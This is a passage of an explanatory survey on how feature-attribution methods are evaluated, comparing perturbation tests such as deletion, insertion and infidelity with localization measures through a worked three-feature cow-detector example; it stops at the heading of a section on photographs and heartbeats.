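# How tests of feature attribution differ: perturbation, localization, randomization and axioms compared

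## Feature attribution and the missing correct answer

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by dividing the credit for it among the features of the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, giving each feature's contribution to one output of the model. For images, software usually displays the numbers over the picture as a heatmap, or saliency map, whose bright areas mark the features with the largest contributions.

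Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for computing attributions, and the results often conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two attributions of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the features in the same order. There is no known correct attribution to compare them with, so other research tests the methods indirectly, using tests based on quite different ideas of what a good attribution is.

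### Attributions, baselines and five methods

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, define an attribution method as a function that takes a model f and an input x with d features and returns d importance scores. The model matters here because a feature's importance to a model can differ from how informative the feature is in the data, as Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. A model may ignore an informative feature, or rely on an uninformative one because it has overfitted.

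Most methods also need a baseline, the reference input that stands for "feature absent". Common choices are a black image, a row of zeros, the average of the data or a blurred copy of the input. Zeros make little sense as a stand-in for a missing word, so *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) tried a language model's special placeholder tokens instead.

Five methods come up often in the literature on testing. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when each feature changes by a tiny amount. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input, normally a straight line, and multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature from baseline to input. Its attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs at those two points.

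Shapley-based methods use a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players, and each feature's score is the average change in output from adding it to a group of the other features.

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, image models whose layers scan for local patterns. It weights each pattern map from a late layer by the map's average gradient, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. The result is a coarse heatmap. Occlusion covers one patch of the input at a time and records how far the output falls.

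### A model with three features

A very small model is enough to show why checking these methods is hard:

f(x) = max(w₁x₁, w₂x₂) + w₃x₃, with weights w = (1, 1, 0).

Suppose the model detects cows. Feature 1 lies on the object, the cow. Feature 2 is a background cue, such as pasture, and feature 3 is an irrelevant patch of sky. The input is (1, 1, 1), with every feature present, and its output is 1. The baseline is (0, 0, 0), and its output is 0. Because the model takes the larger of the first two terms, either the cow or the pasture is enough for an output of 1, and adding the other doesn't change it.

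To compute the Shapley value, we start from the baseline, switch the features on one at a time, and record how much the output rises at each step. With three features, there are six possible orders.

| Order of arrival | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
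| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In each order, whichever of cow and pasture comes earlier gets all the credit. Each comes before the other in half of the orders, so the Shapley attribution is (0.5, 0.5, 0).

The second method for comparison is a fixed object mask. It marks the object without using the model, so it returns (1, 0, 0) for every model. It does not explain the model, but it is a useful control. If a test cannot distinguish the mask from a method that does use the model, a good result on that test is weak evidence.

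The Shapley values hold only for the chosen baseline. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) stress in *Do Explanations Explain?* that importance has meaning only relative to a reference state, and the cow detector shows this. If the baseline is (0, 1, 0), an empty pasture instead of an empty picture, the output is 1 before any feature is added and stays at 1 throughout, so the Shapley attribution becomes (0, 0, 0). The model and the input are the same as before, but the question is now what the cow added to the pasture, which is nothing, instead of why the score is 1 and not 0.

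### Why nobody can look up the answer

The opacity of neural networks is at most half the reason that correct attributions are missing. The correct attribution for the cow detector is still open to dispute, even though nothing about the detector is hidden.

Occlusion removes one feature at a time. The output stays at 1 without the cow because the pasture is sufficient, and it stays at 1 without the pasture because the cow is sufficient. Removing the sky also changes nothing, so occlusion returns (0, 0, 0), even with the original baseline. Khakzar and colleagues describe this same situation, in which two features are each sufficient, and suggest that equal credit for both would be more desirable. That preference is reasonable, but it doesn't make the zeros wrong. The zeros correctly measure the effect of removing each feature alone, while values of one half for the cow and the pasture correctly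 measure what each adds on average over all the orders in which features can be added.

The gradient doesn't determine which attribution is correct either. At (1, 1, 1) the first two terms are tied, and a maximum has no gradient at a tie. Software that splits the gradient equally between tied features returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), while software that assigns it all to the first returns (1, 0, 0), the same values as the mask. Integrated Gradients has the same problem because the two features stay tied along the whole straight line from the baseline.

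Wang and colleagues point out that an attribution has d unknown numbers but the model supplies only one prediction, so infinitely many attributions fit. Requiring the numbers to add up to the change in output, which is 1 here, gives one equation for three unknowns. The attributions (0.5, 0.5, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) all satisfy it, even though the last assigns the whole change to the sky. Further constraints can narrow the choice, but someone has to choose those constraints. Sarpong and Commey conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method". On their account, asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers.

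Researchers must also choose what "only these features are present" means. The calculation above sets absent features to fixed baseline values. One alternative averages over many reference inputs, and another averages over the inputs that would be likely given the features that remain. Sarpong and Commey note that the two averages agree only when the features are statistically independent. Cows and pastures are not independent, so the averages can differ in this example.

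The rest of the difficulty comes from opacity. In the small model, w₃ is visibly zero, so feature 3, the sky, is a null feature: adding or removing it never changes the output, whatever other features are present. An attribution that credits the sky is wrong on nearly any view of importance. (Feature 2 is not null, although removing it from the full input has no effect, because adding it to the baseline raises the output from 0 to 1.) In a trained network, pixels pass through many layers and millions of weights, and nobody can read off which pixels the output depends on. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) gave this ignorance as the reason quantitative evaluation was difficult. Even an attribution that credits a null feature is therefore hard to catch in a real model.

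Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, pointed out that attribution has no agreed definition and that there is no true attribution to compare a method's output with. Both problems remain, and Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, still find no consensus on which properties of an explanation matter most.

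### Faithfulness and plausibility

Early work on attribution relied on people looking at a heatmap and judging whether it made sense. Such a judgement measures plausibility, the degree to which an attribution matches what people expect to see. Faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what the model does. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) warn that an attribution can have one without the other.

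The standard illustration is an image classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Mariotti and colleagues point out that a heatmap highlighting the snow would be faithful to the model but would score very low on a test that rewards heatmaps for highlighting the animal. Changing the cow detector's weights to (0, 1, 0), so that only the pasture counts, reproduces this case. The Shapley attribution becomes (0, 1, 0), while the mask still returns (1, 0, 0), which looks perfect to a person but is entirely wrong about the model.

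When a heatmap highlights the object, people may conclude that the network uses the object when it actually uses something else, an error that *AttributionLab* (2023) attributes to confirmation bias. If the heatmap instead highlights an unexpected area, people cannot tell whether the attribution method or the model has failed, as Dembinsky and colleagues observe. Viewers may then lose trust in a sound model or keep trusting a flawed one.

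Plausibility is still useful because explanations exist for people, and Dembinsky and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard for whether explanations help them. The usual position is that evaluators should first establish that the attribution is faithful, then ask whether anyone can understand it. Mariotti and colleagues argue for that order because an implausible but faithful attribution can still help to diagnose a model. However, Arias-Duart, Mariotti and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Confusion Matrix for Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* that plausibility without faithfulness can produce misleading explanations and wrong decisions.

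### Four families of test and four questions

Nobody can compare an attribution with the true one, so researchers check other things that a faithful attribution should get right. Their tests fall into four families. Perturbation tests change the parts of the input that the attribution ranks as important or unimportant and measure how the output changes. Localization tests mark a region of the input where the evidence should lie and measure how much of the attribution falls inside it. Randomization tests scramble the model's weights or training labels and check whether the attribution changes. Axiomatic tests start from properties that a good attribution must have and establish by proof or experiment whether a method has them.

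Four questions bring out how the families differ.

1. What does the test take importance to be? If a test deletes features, then a feature matters to the extent that its deletion changes the output.
2. Does the test build a pseudo-ground truth, that is, a constructed answer that it treats as correct because the true one is unknown?
3. Do its inputs stay in distribution, meaning that they resemble the data the model trained on? A model's response to an input unlike anything in its training may reveal little about its ordinary behaviour.
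4. Does it yield a score, a number that ranks methods, or a verdict, which only separates those that pass from those that fail?

One-word answers are possible, as a first approximation.

| Family | Importance is | Pseudo-ground truth? | In distribution? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | effect | no | no | score |
| Localization | location | yes | yes | score |
| Randomization | dependence | no | yes | verdict |
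| Axiomatic | conformity | no | yes | verdict |

Some cells in this table are already disputed, and the evidence on each family will complicate most of the rows. The "no" for perturbed inputs is the least controversial, because both Mariotti and colleagues and *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues) treat the shift away from ordinary data as a main weakness of perturbation tests. But some of these tests replace the removed parts of the input with likely content to avoid that shift.

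The "yes" for localization in the same column applies when the test uses ordinary photographs. Some later versions paste several images or sentences together, and the model's training data may not have included such composites.

Papers disagree about how to classify the randomization test. Gevaert and colleagues call the scrambled model a relative form of ground truth and leave the test out of their benchmark because it only passes or fails a method. Mariotti and colleagues class the test as numerical, since one can measure the distance between the attributions for the original and scrambled models and rank methods by it. Both descriptions are accurate, but being able to measure the distance doesn't establish that a larger one means a better method.

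The axiomatic row is most accurate for proofs, which need no inputs. Khakzar and colleagues run experiments instead. They generate image patches on random noise, so that one patch is a null feature by design, and compute the share of the attribution that falls on it. The resulting score comes from inputs that look nothing like photographs.

### How others sort the tests

Published groupings of these tests differ, mostly because researchers disagree about where randomization belongs. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) divides the tests into sanity checks, localization and perturbation. Sanity checks test for basic properties that any method must satisfy, for example that the attribution depends on the model's parameters. Khakzar and colleagues divide the tests into perturbation, ground truth and axiomatic, and put randomization in the axiomatic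 group.

One can reasonably group randomization tests with axioms, because "the attribution must change when the model does" is a property one can demand of a method, just like "a null feature must get zero". The reasons to separate them are practical. Most axioms concern how an attribution relates to one fixed model, and one can often prove from a method's formula that it satisfies them. A randomization test needs a second, damaged model and a measure of how much two attributions differ, and both introduce difficulties.

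The software toolkit Quantus (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2022) sorts tests into six categories: faithfulness, robustness, localization, complexity, randomization and axiomatic. Its first published version had 27 tests, including nine for faithfulness, six for localization, three for axioms and two for randomization. Robustness tests measure whether an attribution stays stable under slight changes to the input, and complexity tests measure whether it concentrates on a few features. User studies are another kind of test.

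The Quantus label "faithfulness" covers roughly what others call perturbation, but faithfulness is a property of attributions, and perturbing the input is one way to test for it. Dembinsky and colleagues, who call this property fidelity, also count randomization tests as evidence of it. They list comparison with an annotated or synthetic dataset under both fidelity and plausibility, which makes sense because such a comparison measures one or the other depending on who marked the region and why.

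Tests can also be divided in other ways. Gevaert and colleagues distinguish human evaluation, axioms and quantitative measures. Mariotti and colleagues separate categorical tests, such as axioms, from numerical ones that can rank methods. *Unifying VXAI* sorts tests by how deeply they intervene, with no level reserved for axioms. Its five levels are inspecting the attribution alone, observing the model, changing the input, changing the model, and requiring specially prepared data or models.

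The kind of model matters as well. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) leaves two of the four families out of its benchmark. It excludes axioms because they are often tied to particular classes of method, and randomization because it is more useful for deep networks, where the parameters are central to the explanation. That leaves faithfulness, robustness and complexity.

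Researchers have proposed some families of tests far more often than others. In a count by Dembinsky and colleagues, which covers explanations of every kind, 119 publications propose some version of comparison with a prepared dataset, and 75 propose using the explanation to guide perturbations of the input. Only five propose a test that randomizes the model's parameters, and two propose one that randomizes its training data.

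## The perturbation family: change the input and watch the output

Removing a feature should change a model's output if the feature matters to that output, and leave it unchanged otherwise. Perturbation tests check attributions against this expectation. They only require running the model on altered inputs, so they work on any model and don't need labeled data or a marked correct region.

Researchers developed these tests partly because they distrusted human judgements of heatmaps. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, give the example of a handwritten 3. A heatmap that covers the whole digit looks sensible, but a network may tell a 3 from an 8 by the empty space on the left, where an 8 would have strokes. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, add that comparing a heatmap with a box around the object penalizes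 a correct explanation if the classifier relies on the background, as in the example of the huskies and the snow. A perturbation test removes the background and records how the classifier's output changes.

### Removing features in order

Samek and colleagues treat a heatmap as a ranking of image regions. Their test removes the top-ranked region from the original image x⁽⁰⁾ to produce x⁽¹⁾, then the next region to produce x⁽²⁾, and continues for L steps, recording the model's score f for the class it originally predicted. If the ranking is good, the score falls early. They call this order "most relevant first" and summarize the fall by the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

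AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], averaged over all images.

A larger AOPC is better when the most relevant regions are removed first. Removing the least relevant regions first should keep the score high for as long as possible, so a smaller area over that curve is better. *The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) combines the two orders into one number, the area between the curves, which should be large.

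In their experiments, Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three datasets. They replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values until they had replaced about 16% of each image, and repeated this ten times to reduce the effect of chance. They used random values so that a region would count as relevant only if arbitrary replacements lowered the score. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network while preserving its total, had the largest AOPC on all three datasets. A gradient-based method did worse than a random order on one of the three.

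### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two widely used versions of the test. Deletion sets pixels to zero in batches, from highest-ranked to lowest, until the whole image is black. It plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed, and a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, with a larger area being better.

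"RISE: Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation of Black-box Models" applied both tests to ResNet50, a standard image classifier. RISE, the attribution method it introduced, came first on both, with a deletion area of 0.108 (lower is better) and an insertion area of 0.727 (higher is better), against 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE resembles the two tests because it also covers parts of the image and measures the model's score. It does this with random masks, then averages them, weighting each by the score for the masked image.

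In the cow detector, removing a feature means setting it to zero. Each curve has four points, with 0, 1/3, 2/3 and all of the features removed. The Shapley attribution (0.5, 0.5, 0) puts the cow and the pasture first, in either order, and the sky last. The output stays at 1 after one removal and drops to 0 after two. By the trapezoid rule, the deletion area is 1/3 + 1/6 + 0 = 0.50.

The fixed mask (1, 0, 0) ranks the cow first but leaves the pasture and the sky tied. The area is again 0.50 if the pasture goes next, but 0.83 if the sky does, because the output then stays at 1 until the last step. The average is 0.67, so the test correctly scores the mask worse than the Shapley attribution.

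Insertion gives both attributions the same score, 0.83. Each ranks either the cow or the pasture first, and inserting that feature alone raises the output to 1, so the order of the remaining features makes no difference.

| Ranking | AOPC (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
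| Fixed mask | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Random order | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |

Occlusion gives all three features an attribution of 0 here, so it can't rank them and gets the same scores as a random order. In *One Wave To Explain Them All*, Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025) call the measure in the last column "faithfulness" and apply it to sounds, images and three-dimensional scans.

The gap is much wider if the model relies on the pasture alone, with weights (0, 1, 0). The Shapley attribution is also (0, 1, 0). Its deletion area is 0.17, against 0.67 for the mask, and its insertion area is 0.83, against 0.33. A random order gets 0.50 on both tests, so the mask, which looks perfect to a person, does worse than chance. Supporters of perturbation tests want to catch this kind of error.

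Insertion is the least-relevant-first test run backwards if both use the same removal rule, because they then pass through the same partial inputs. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) derive this equivalence in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, where they define deletion as removing the least relevant features first. They also note that the equivalence usually fails in practice, because the standard protocol replaces missing features with zeros for deletion and with a blurred image for insertion.

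### Testing the numbers as well as the order

The tests so far use only the ranking of features. An attribution of (0.5, 0.4, 0) gets the same deletion area as (100, 1, 0), although the two assign very different contributions to the features. Two other tests compare the attribution values themselves with changes in the output.

Ancona and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, developed one perturbation test after comparing two attribution methods on a network that had to recognize a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. When they removed pixels one at a time, following occlusion's ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the ranking from Integrated Gradients changed it faster. They concluded that occlusion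 better describes each pixel in isolation, while Integrated Gradients better captures the combined effect of many pixels.

Their test, Sensitivity-n, fixes the number of features removed at once. An attribution a satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n features,

Σᵢ∈S aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with the features in S set to zero).

The cow detector shows why Sensitivity-n is hard to satisfy for every n. Removing any one feature changes nothing, so Sensitivity-1 requires the attribution to be (0, 0, 0). But removing all three lowers the output by 1, so Sensitivity-3 requires the three values to sum to 1, and no attribution can satisfy both. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that the five methods they compared satisfy Sensitivity-n for all n only if the model behaves linearly.

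In practice they measure how close a method comes by drawing 100 random sets of n features for each n and computing the correlation between the summed attributions and the changes in output. Values near 1 are better. For pairs of features in the cow detector, the Shapley attribution gives sums of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the true drops are 1, 0 and 0. The correlation is exactly 1, even though two of the three sums are wrong, because correlation ignores a constant shift and a change of scale. The mask's correlation is 0.5. For single features the correlation is undefined, because all three drops are zero and so do not vary.

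Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replace the correlation with a squared error and allow any kind of perturbation. If I is the amount subtracted from the input, drawn at random from a chosen distribution, then

infidelity = E[(I · a − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²].

The term I · a is the change in output that the attribution predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual change. A lower score is better. For the cow detector, I has a 1 for each removed feature and a 0 for the rest.

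| Removals tested | Shapley (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Fixed mask (1, 0, 0) | Occlusion (0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0 |
| All three at once | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Every non-empty set, equally often | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Occlusion gets a perfect score in the first row and the worst score in the second. Yeh and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The gradient has the lowest infidelity when the perturbations are tiny changes to one feature at a time. Occlusion has the lowest when they set one feature at a time to zero, and the Shapley value does when they remove sets of features with a particular weighting by size. The choice of perturbations therefore nearly determines which method scores best, which supports the objection that such a test is itself an attribution method.

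Even the attribution with the lowest infidelity can give a null feature a nonzero score. If every set of features is equally likely, the optimum for the cow detector is (0.375, 0.375, −0.125), with an infidelity of 0.09. The sky is a null feature, but its negative score implies that it is evidence against a cow. That score slightly improves the predictions for other sets of features, and infidelity depends only on the total squared error across all sets.

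Infidelity also takes a lot of computation to estimate for real inputs, which have too many possible perturbations to test. Iselborn and colleagues found that estimates from small random samples varied widely, and used 640 model evaluations for each explanation. Their alternative removes features in a fixed order, which takes 40 evaluations and involves no randomness.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

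For text, a common approach is to select the few words with the highest attributions and test them as a group. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set out the two standard measures, which come from earlier work by DeYoung and colleagues. If R is the set of selected words and s is the probability of the predicted class,

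sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R), and comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R).

A good explanation should have low sufficiency, because the selected words should support the prediction by themselves, and high comprehensiveness, because removing them should weaken the prediction.

If we select only the cow in the cow detector, sufficiency is 0, the best possible value, because the cow alone gives an output of 1. Comprehensiveness is also 0, but that is the worst possible value, because the pasture keeps the output at 1 after the cow is removed. If we select two features, the Shapley attribution gives the cow and the pasture, for a comprehensiveness of 1. The mask gives the cow and either the pasture or the sky, for an average comprehensiveness of 0.5.

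Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. On their account, "the explanation reflects the model's behaviour" leaves several choices open, including which altered inputs to try, which response counts in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results, and these choices differ from test to test. They therefore don't conclude that one of the three must be mistaken.

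### How the removal rule changes a ranking

All of these tests assume that the removal rule makes a feature absent, but a black patch can itself be evidence for a class. Petsiuk and colleagues worried about this when they designed insertion. If the first pixels restored to a plain gray canvas form an oval, the classifier may label the image a balloon. Starting from a blurred image avoids such sharp edges.

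The deletion test doesn't blur the pixels it removes, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. That is sensible, but the insertion test does use blurring to hide pixels. Because the two tests remove information in different ways, a method's scores on them are not directly comparable.

*Back to the Baseline* (December 2025) tested how much deletion scores depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. It computed the scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, using over 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and varied only the replacement. The replacements included zero, the mean, the median, random noise, the average of the surrounding area, and versions that kept some of the image's frequency content. The ranking of the methods depended strongly on the replacement, and the same instability appeared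 with a vision transformer, a newer kind of image model.

The problem arises even in a simple model. Suppose f(x) = x₁ + x₂ and the input is (0.9, 0.6). Setting feature 1 to zero lowers the output by 0.9, and setting feature 2 to zero lowers it by 0.6, so the best deletion ranking puts feature 1 first. Now suppose the features' averages in the data are 0.8 and 0.2. Replacing feature 1 with its average lowers the output by only 0.1, while replacing feature 2 lowers it by 0.4, so the best ranking puts feature 2 first. In a linear model with weights wᵢ and replacement values bᵢ, removing feature i lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), so the best ranking depends on the replacement values as well as the model.

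The two replacements involve different comparisons, so neither ranking is wrong. The same is true when attributions are computed with different baselines. A deletion score therefore means little unless the researcher reports the removal rule and can explain why that comparison is the relevant one. A ranking that holds under several rules is better evidence than one obtained with black pixels alone.

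In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found that the outline of the removed pixels also leaks information about the image, whatever values replace them. Some researchers retrain the model on altered images or fill the gaps with a generative model, mainly because ordinary removal produces inputs unlike anything in the training data.

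### Effects, order and grouping

Perturbation tests also equate importance with a change in output, which is misleading when features can substitute for each other, as the cow and the pasture do. A test that removes each feature separately scores both as irrelevant, because the other is still there to support the output. Deletion removes features cumulatively, which solves the problem in this example but makes the result depend on which features have already been removed.

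A second difficulty is that some methods aren't designed to predict the effect of removing a feature. The gradient, for example, measures slope, and a feature can have a steep slope but contribute little. Take f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (0.1, 1). The gradient is (3, 1), which describes the model exactly. But setting feature 1 to zero lowers the output by 0.3, while setting feature 2 to zero lowers it by 1, so a deletion test penalizes the gradient for ranking feature 1 first.

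Iselborn and colleagues trained linear models on skin-lesion images and credit records, and found that the gradient scored about as low as random numbers under ordered removal. Methods that compare the input with a baseline, such as Integrated Gradients, scored much higher. The correction Iselborn and colleagues propose accounts for the direction of each change. If a replacement raises a feature's value and the attribution is positive, the output ought to rise, and the corrected test no longer counts that rise as an error. The corrected test is more appropriate than plain deletion for someone who wants to know which small changes would alter a decision.

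There is a good deal of evidence that the order, grouping and number of removals can decide the result, contrary to the remaining assumption behind these tests. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reported that concentrated heatmaps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out ones on insertion. Insertion starts far from the real image, so a spread-out map helps by restoring supporting detail in many places. The paper recommends deletion because its early steps stay close to the input the attribution is supposed to explain.

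Studies also stop at different points. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that most use every pixel, but others stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of them. Ancona and colleagues observed that the curves for different methods can cross, so the stopping point alone can determine which method ranks first. The size of each removal matters too. Yeh and colleagues prefer to remove whole squares because deleting scattered pixels loses little information while their neighbours remain.

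Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, tested how much such choices affect rankings. They compared eight attribution methods using six image-model architectures, four datasets and both removal orders. Rankings often differed sharply when the model, dataset or removal order changed, but were much more stable across snapshots of the same model during training. The scores therefore measure something repeatable about a particular setup, not just noise, but it may not carry over to another setup.

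### Language, video and forecasting models

Researchers still rely on these tests in 2026, including for models very different from the image classifiers of 2015. Both Møller and colleagues and *Learn to Rank* (2026) train attribution methods to score well on the insertion and deletion tests.

For language models, deleting words outright can leave text that no person would write. To try to limit this, the soft sufficiency test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution, and the soft comprehensiveness test removes each word with that probability. Both tests then measure how much the model's next-word predictions change, and higher scores are better.

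Huang and Chan (2026) showed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that, under this procedure, a method with higher attributions on average keeps more words, so it can get a better sufficiency score without identifying the right ones. They correct for this by raising all of a method's attributions to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the words on average.

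The table shows the flaw and the effect of the correction for the cow detector. The soft sufficiency score is the average output that remains, and the soft comprehensiveness score is the average drop in output. An attribution of 0.9 for every feature doesn't rank the features at all, but before the correction it scores better than the Shapley attribution on both tests.

| Attribution | Sufficiency, uncorrected | Comprehensiveness, uncorrected | Sufficiency, equal share kept | Comprehensiveness, equal share removed |
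|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for every feature | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Shapley (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Fixed mask (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

With the average set to one third for all three, the Shapley attribution now ranks above the uninformative one. But even with this correction, the mask still ranks first on sufficiency and last on comprehensiveness, because keeping the cow guarantees an output of 1 and removing only the cow doesn't change the output.

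Huang and Chan applied the corrected tests to versions of the open language models Llama and Mistral. Their own attribution method did well on comprehensiveness, and no method dominated on sufficiency. They also had to choose how to treat attention, the mechanism in language models that sets how much each word draws on the others, because removing words changes it. This choice doesn't arise for simpler models. One version of their test recomputes attention after the removal, which shows which words could be useful to the model. The other keeps attention at its original values, which shows what each word contributed in the original context.

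*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) tests attributions for VideoMamba, a video classifier. It subtracts the most-relevant-first area from the insertion area, replaces removed pixels with the dataset's average, and scores the choice of frames separately from the choice of regions within frames. On one size of the model, the paper's method, also called READ, was the best at picking frames on two of three datasets, but MambaLRP, a version of relevance propagation, was better at picking regions on all three.

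They also included a control much like the fixed mask, a map that always favours the centre and uses neither the model nor the predicted class. On one dataset it scored 0.10 for regions, compared with 0.21 for Integrated Gradients and −0.03 for a random map. The centre map presumably scored above zero because the action in those clips tends to be near the middle of the frame. A positive score on that dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method reflects the model, and the margin over the centre map is more informative. On another dataset the centre map scored only 0.01.

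Forecasting needs a different definition of success, because a sales forecast has no predicted class whose probability should fall. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) measures how much the forecast changes, whether up or down. The curves therefore run in the opposite directions from those for images, with a good deletion curve rising quickly and a good insertion curve falling quickly towards zero as the forecast returns to its original value.

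Kechyn tested 30 sales series, drawn at random from about 175,000 for a grocery chain, and compared the attribution's order with a random one. The attribution did better by an average of 0.22 on deletion and 0.27 on insertion, and both differences were statistically significant. But the standard deviations across series were 0.24 and 0.44, so the result supports the method on average but doesn't show that any particular forecast has a good explanation. A random order is also easy to beat. In the cow detector, the fixed mask beats it by 0.06 on deletion and 0.11 on insertion without using the model.

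## The localization family: compare the attribution with a marked region

Localization tests compare the attribution with a marked region instead of changing the input, so they need no removal rule. If a model recognizes cows from the pixels that show them, a good attribution for the class "cow" should lie on the animal.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, argue that a test should use the original model and image, because the attribution is supposed to explain those. Localization tests do this, unlike perturbation and randomization tests. They also take little extra work, because many image collections already include boxes or outlines that people drew around objects for other purposes.

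### Measuring the overlap

The simplest measure is the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. It uses only the point with the highest attribution, which counts as a hit if it lies on an object of the class in question and as a miss otherwise. The score is the share of hits, averaged over the classes. An attribution can score a hit without covering the whole object.

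Relevance mass accuracy, from Arras and colleagues, uses every value. If R is the marked region,

mass accuracy = Σᵢ∈R aᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢ.

*SUNY* (2023) calls the same ratio the "energy-based pointing game" and uses a box as the region. The ratio is a share only if no value is negative, so researchers usually discard negative attributions. Colour images also have three values per pixel, one per colour channel. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the three values and reported the best result for each method, so their scores show what a method can achieve with tuning.

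Relevance rank accuracy uses only the order of the pixels. If the region contains K pixels, it takes the K pixels with the highest attributions and computes the share that lie in the region:

rank accuracy = |top K ∩ R| / K.

Top-k intersection is the same calculation with a number k that the researcher chooses. *XAI-guided Insulator Anomaly Detection for Imbalanced Datasets* (2024) uses it with outlines of damaged parts on electrical insulators. A small k tests only the peak of the heatmap, while a k larger than the region makes a perfect score impossible. Large regions are easier to hit by chance. *Interpretable Semantic Photo Geolocation* (2021) corrects for this by dividing the score by the region's share of the image, so that the score expected by chance is 1 for a region of any size.

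An older measure, intersection over union, keeps the pixels whose attribution exceeds a threshold and divides their overlap with the marked region by the total area the two cover. Arras and colleagues object that this rewards covering the whole object, although a classifier may need only part of it. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025) adds that the measure treats strong and weak attributions alike once they pass the threshold.

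For the cow detector, we draw the box around feature 1, the cow. The table gives the average score where features are tied.

| Attribution | Pointing game | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Top-2 intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed mask (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Occlusion (0, 0, 0) | 0.33 | undefined | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Shapley (0, 1, 0), for the model that uses only the pasture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

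The mask scores best on the first three measures without using the model. The Shapley attribution places half its mass outside the box because it also credits the pasture. For the model that relies only on the pasture, mass accuracy is 0 for the Shapley attribution and still 1 for the mask. The deletion test ranked them in the opposite order.

### Results on photographs and heartbeats

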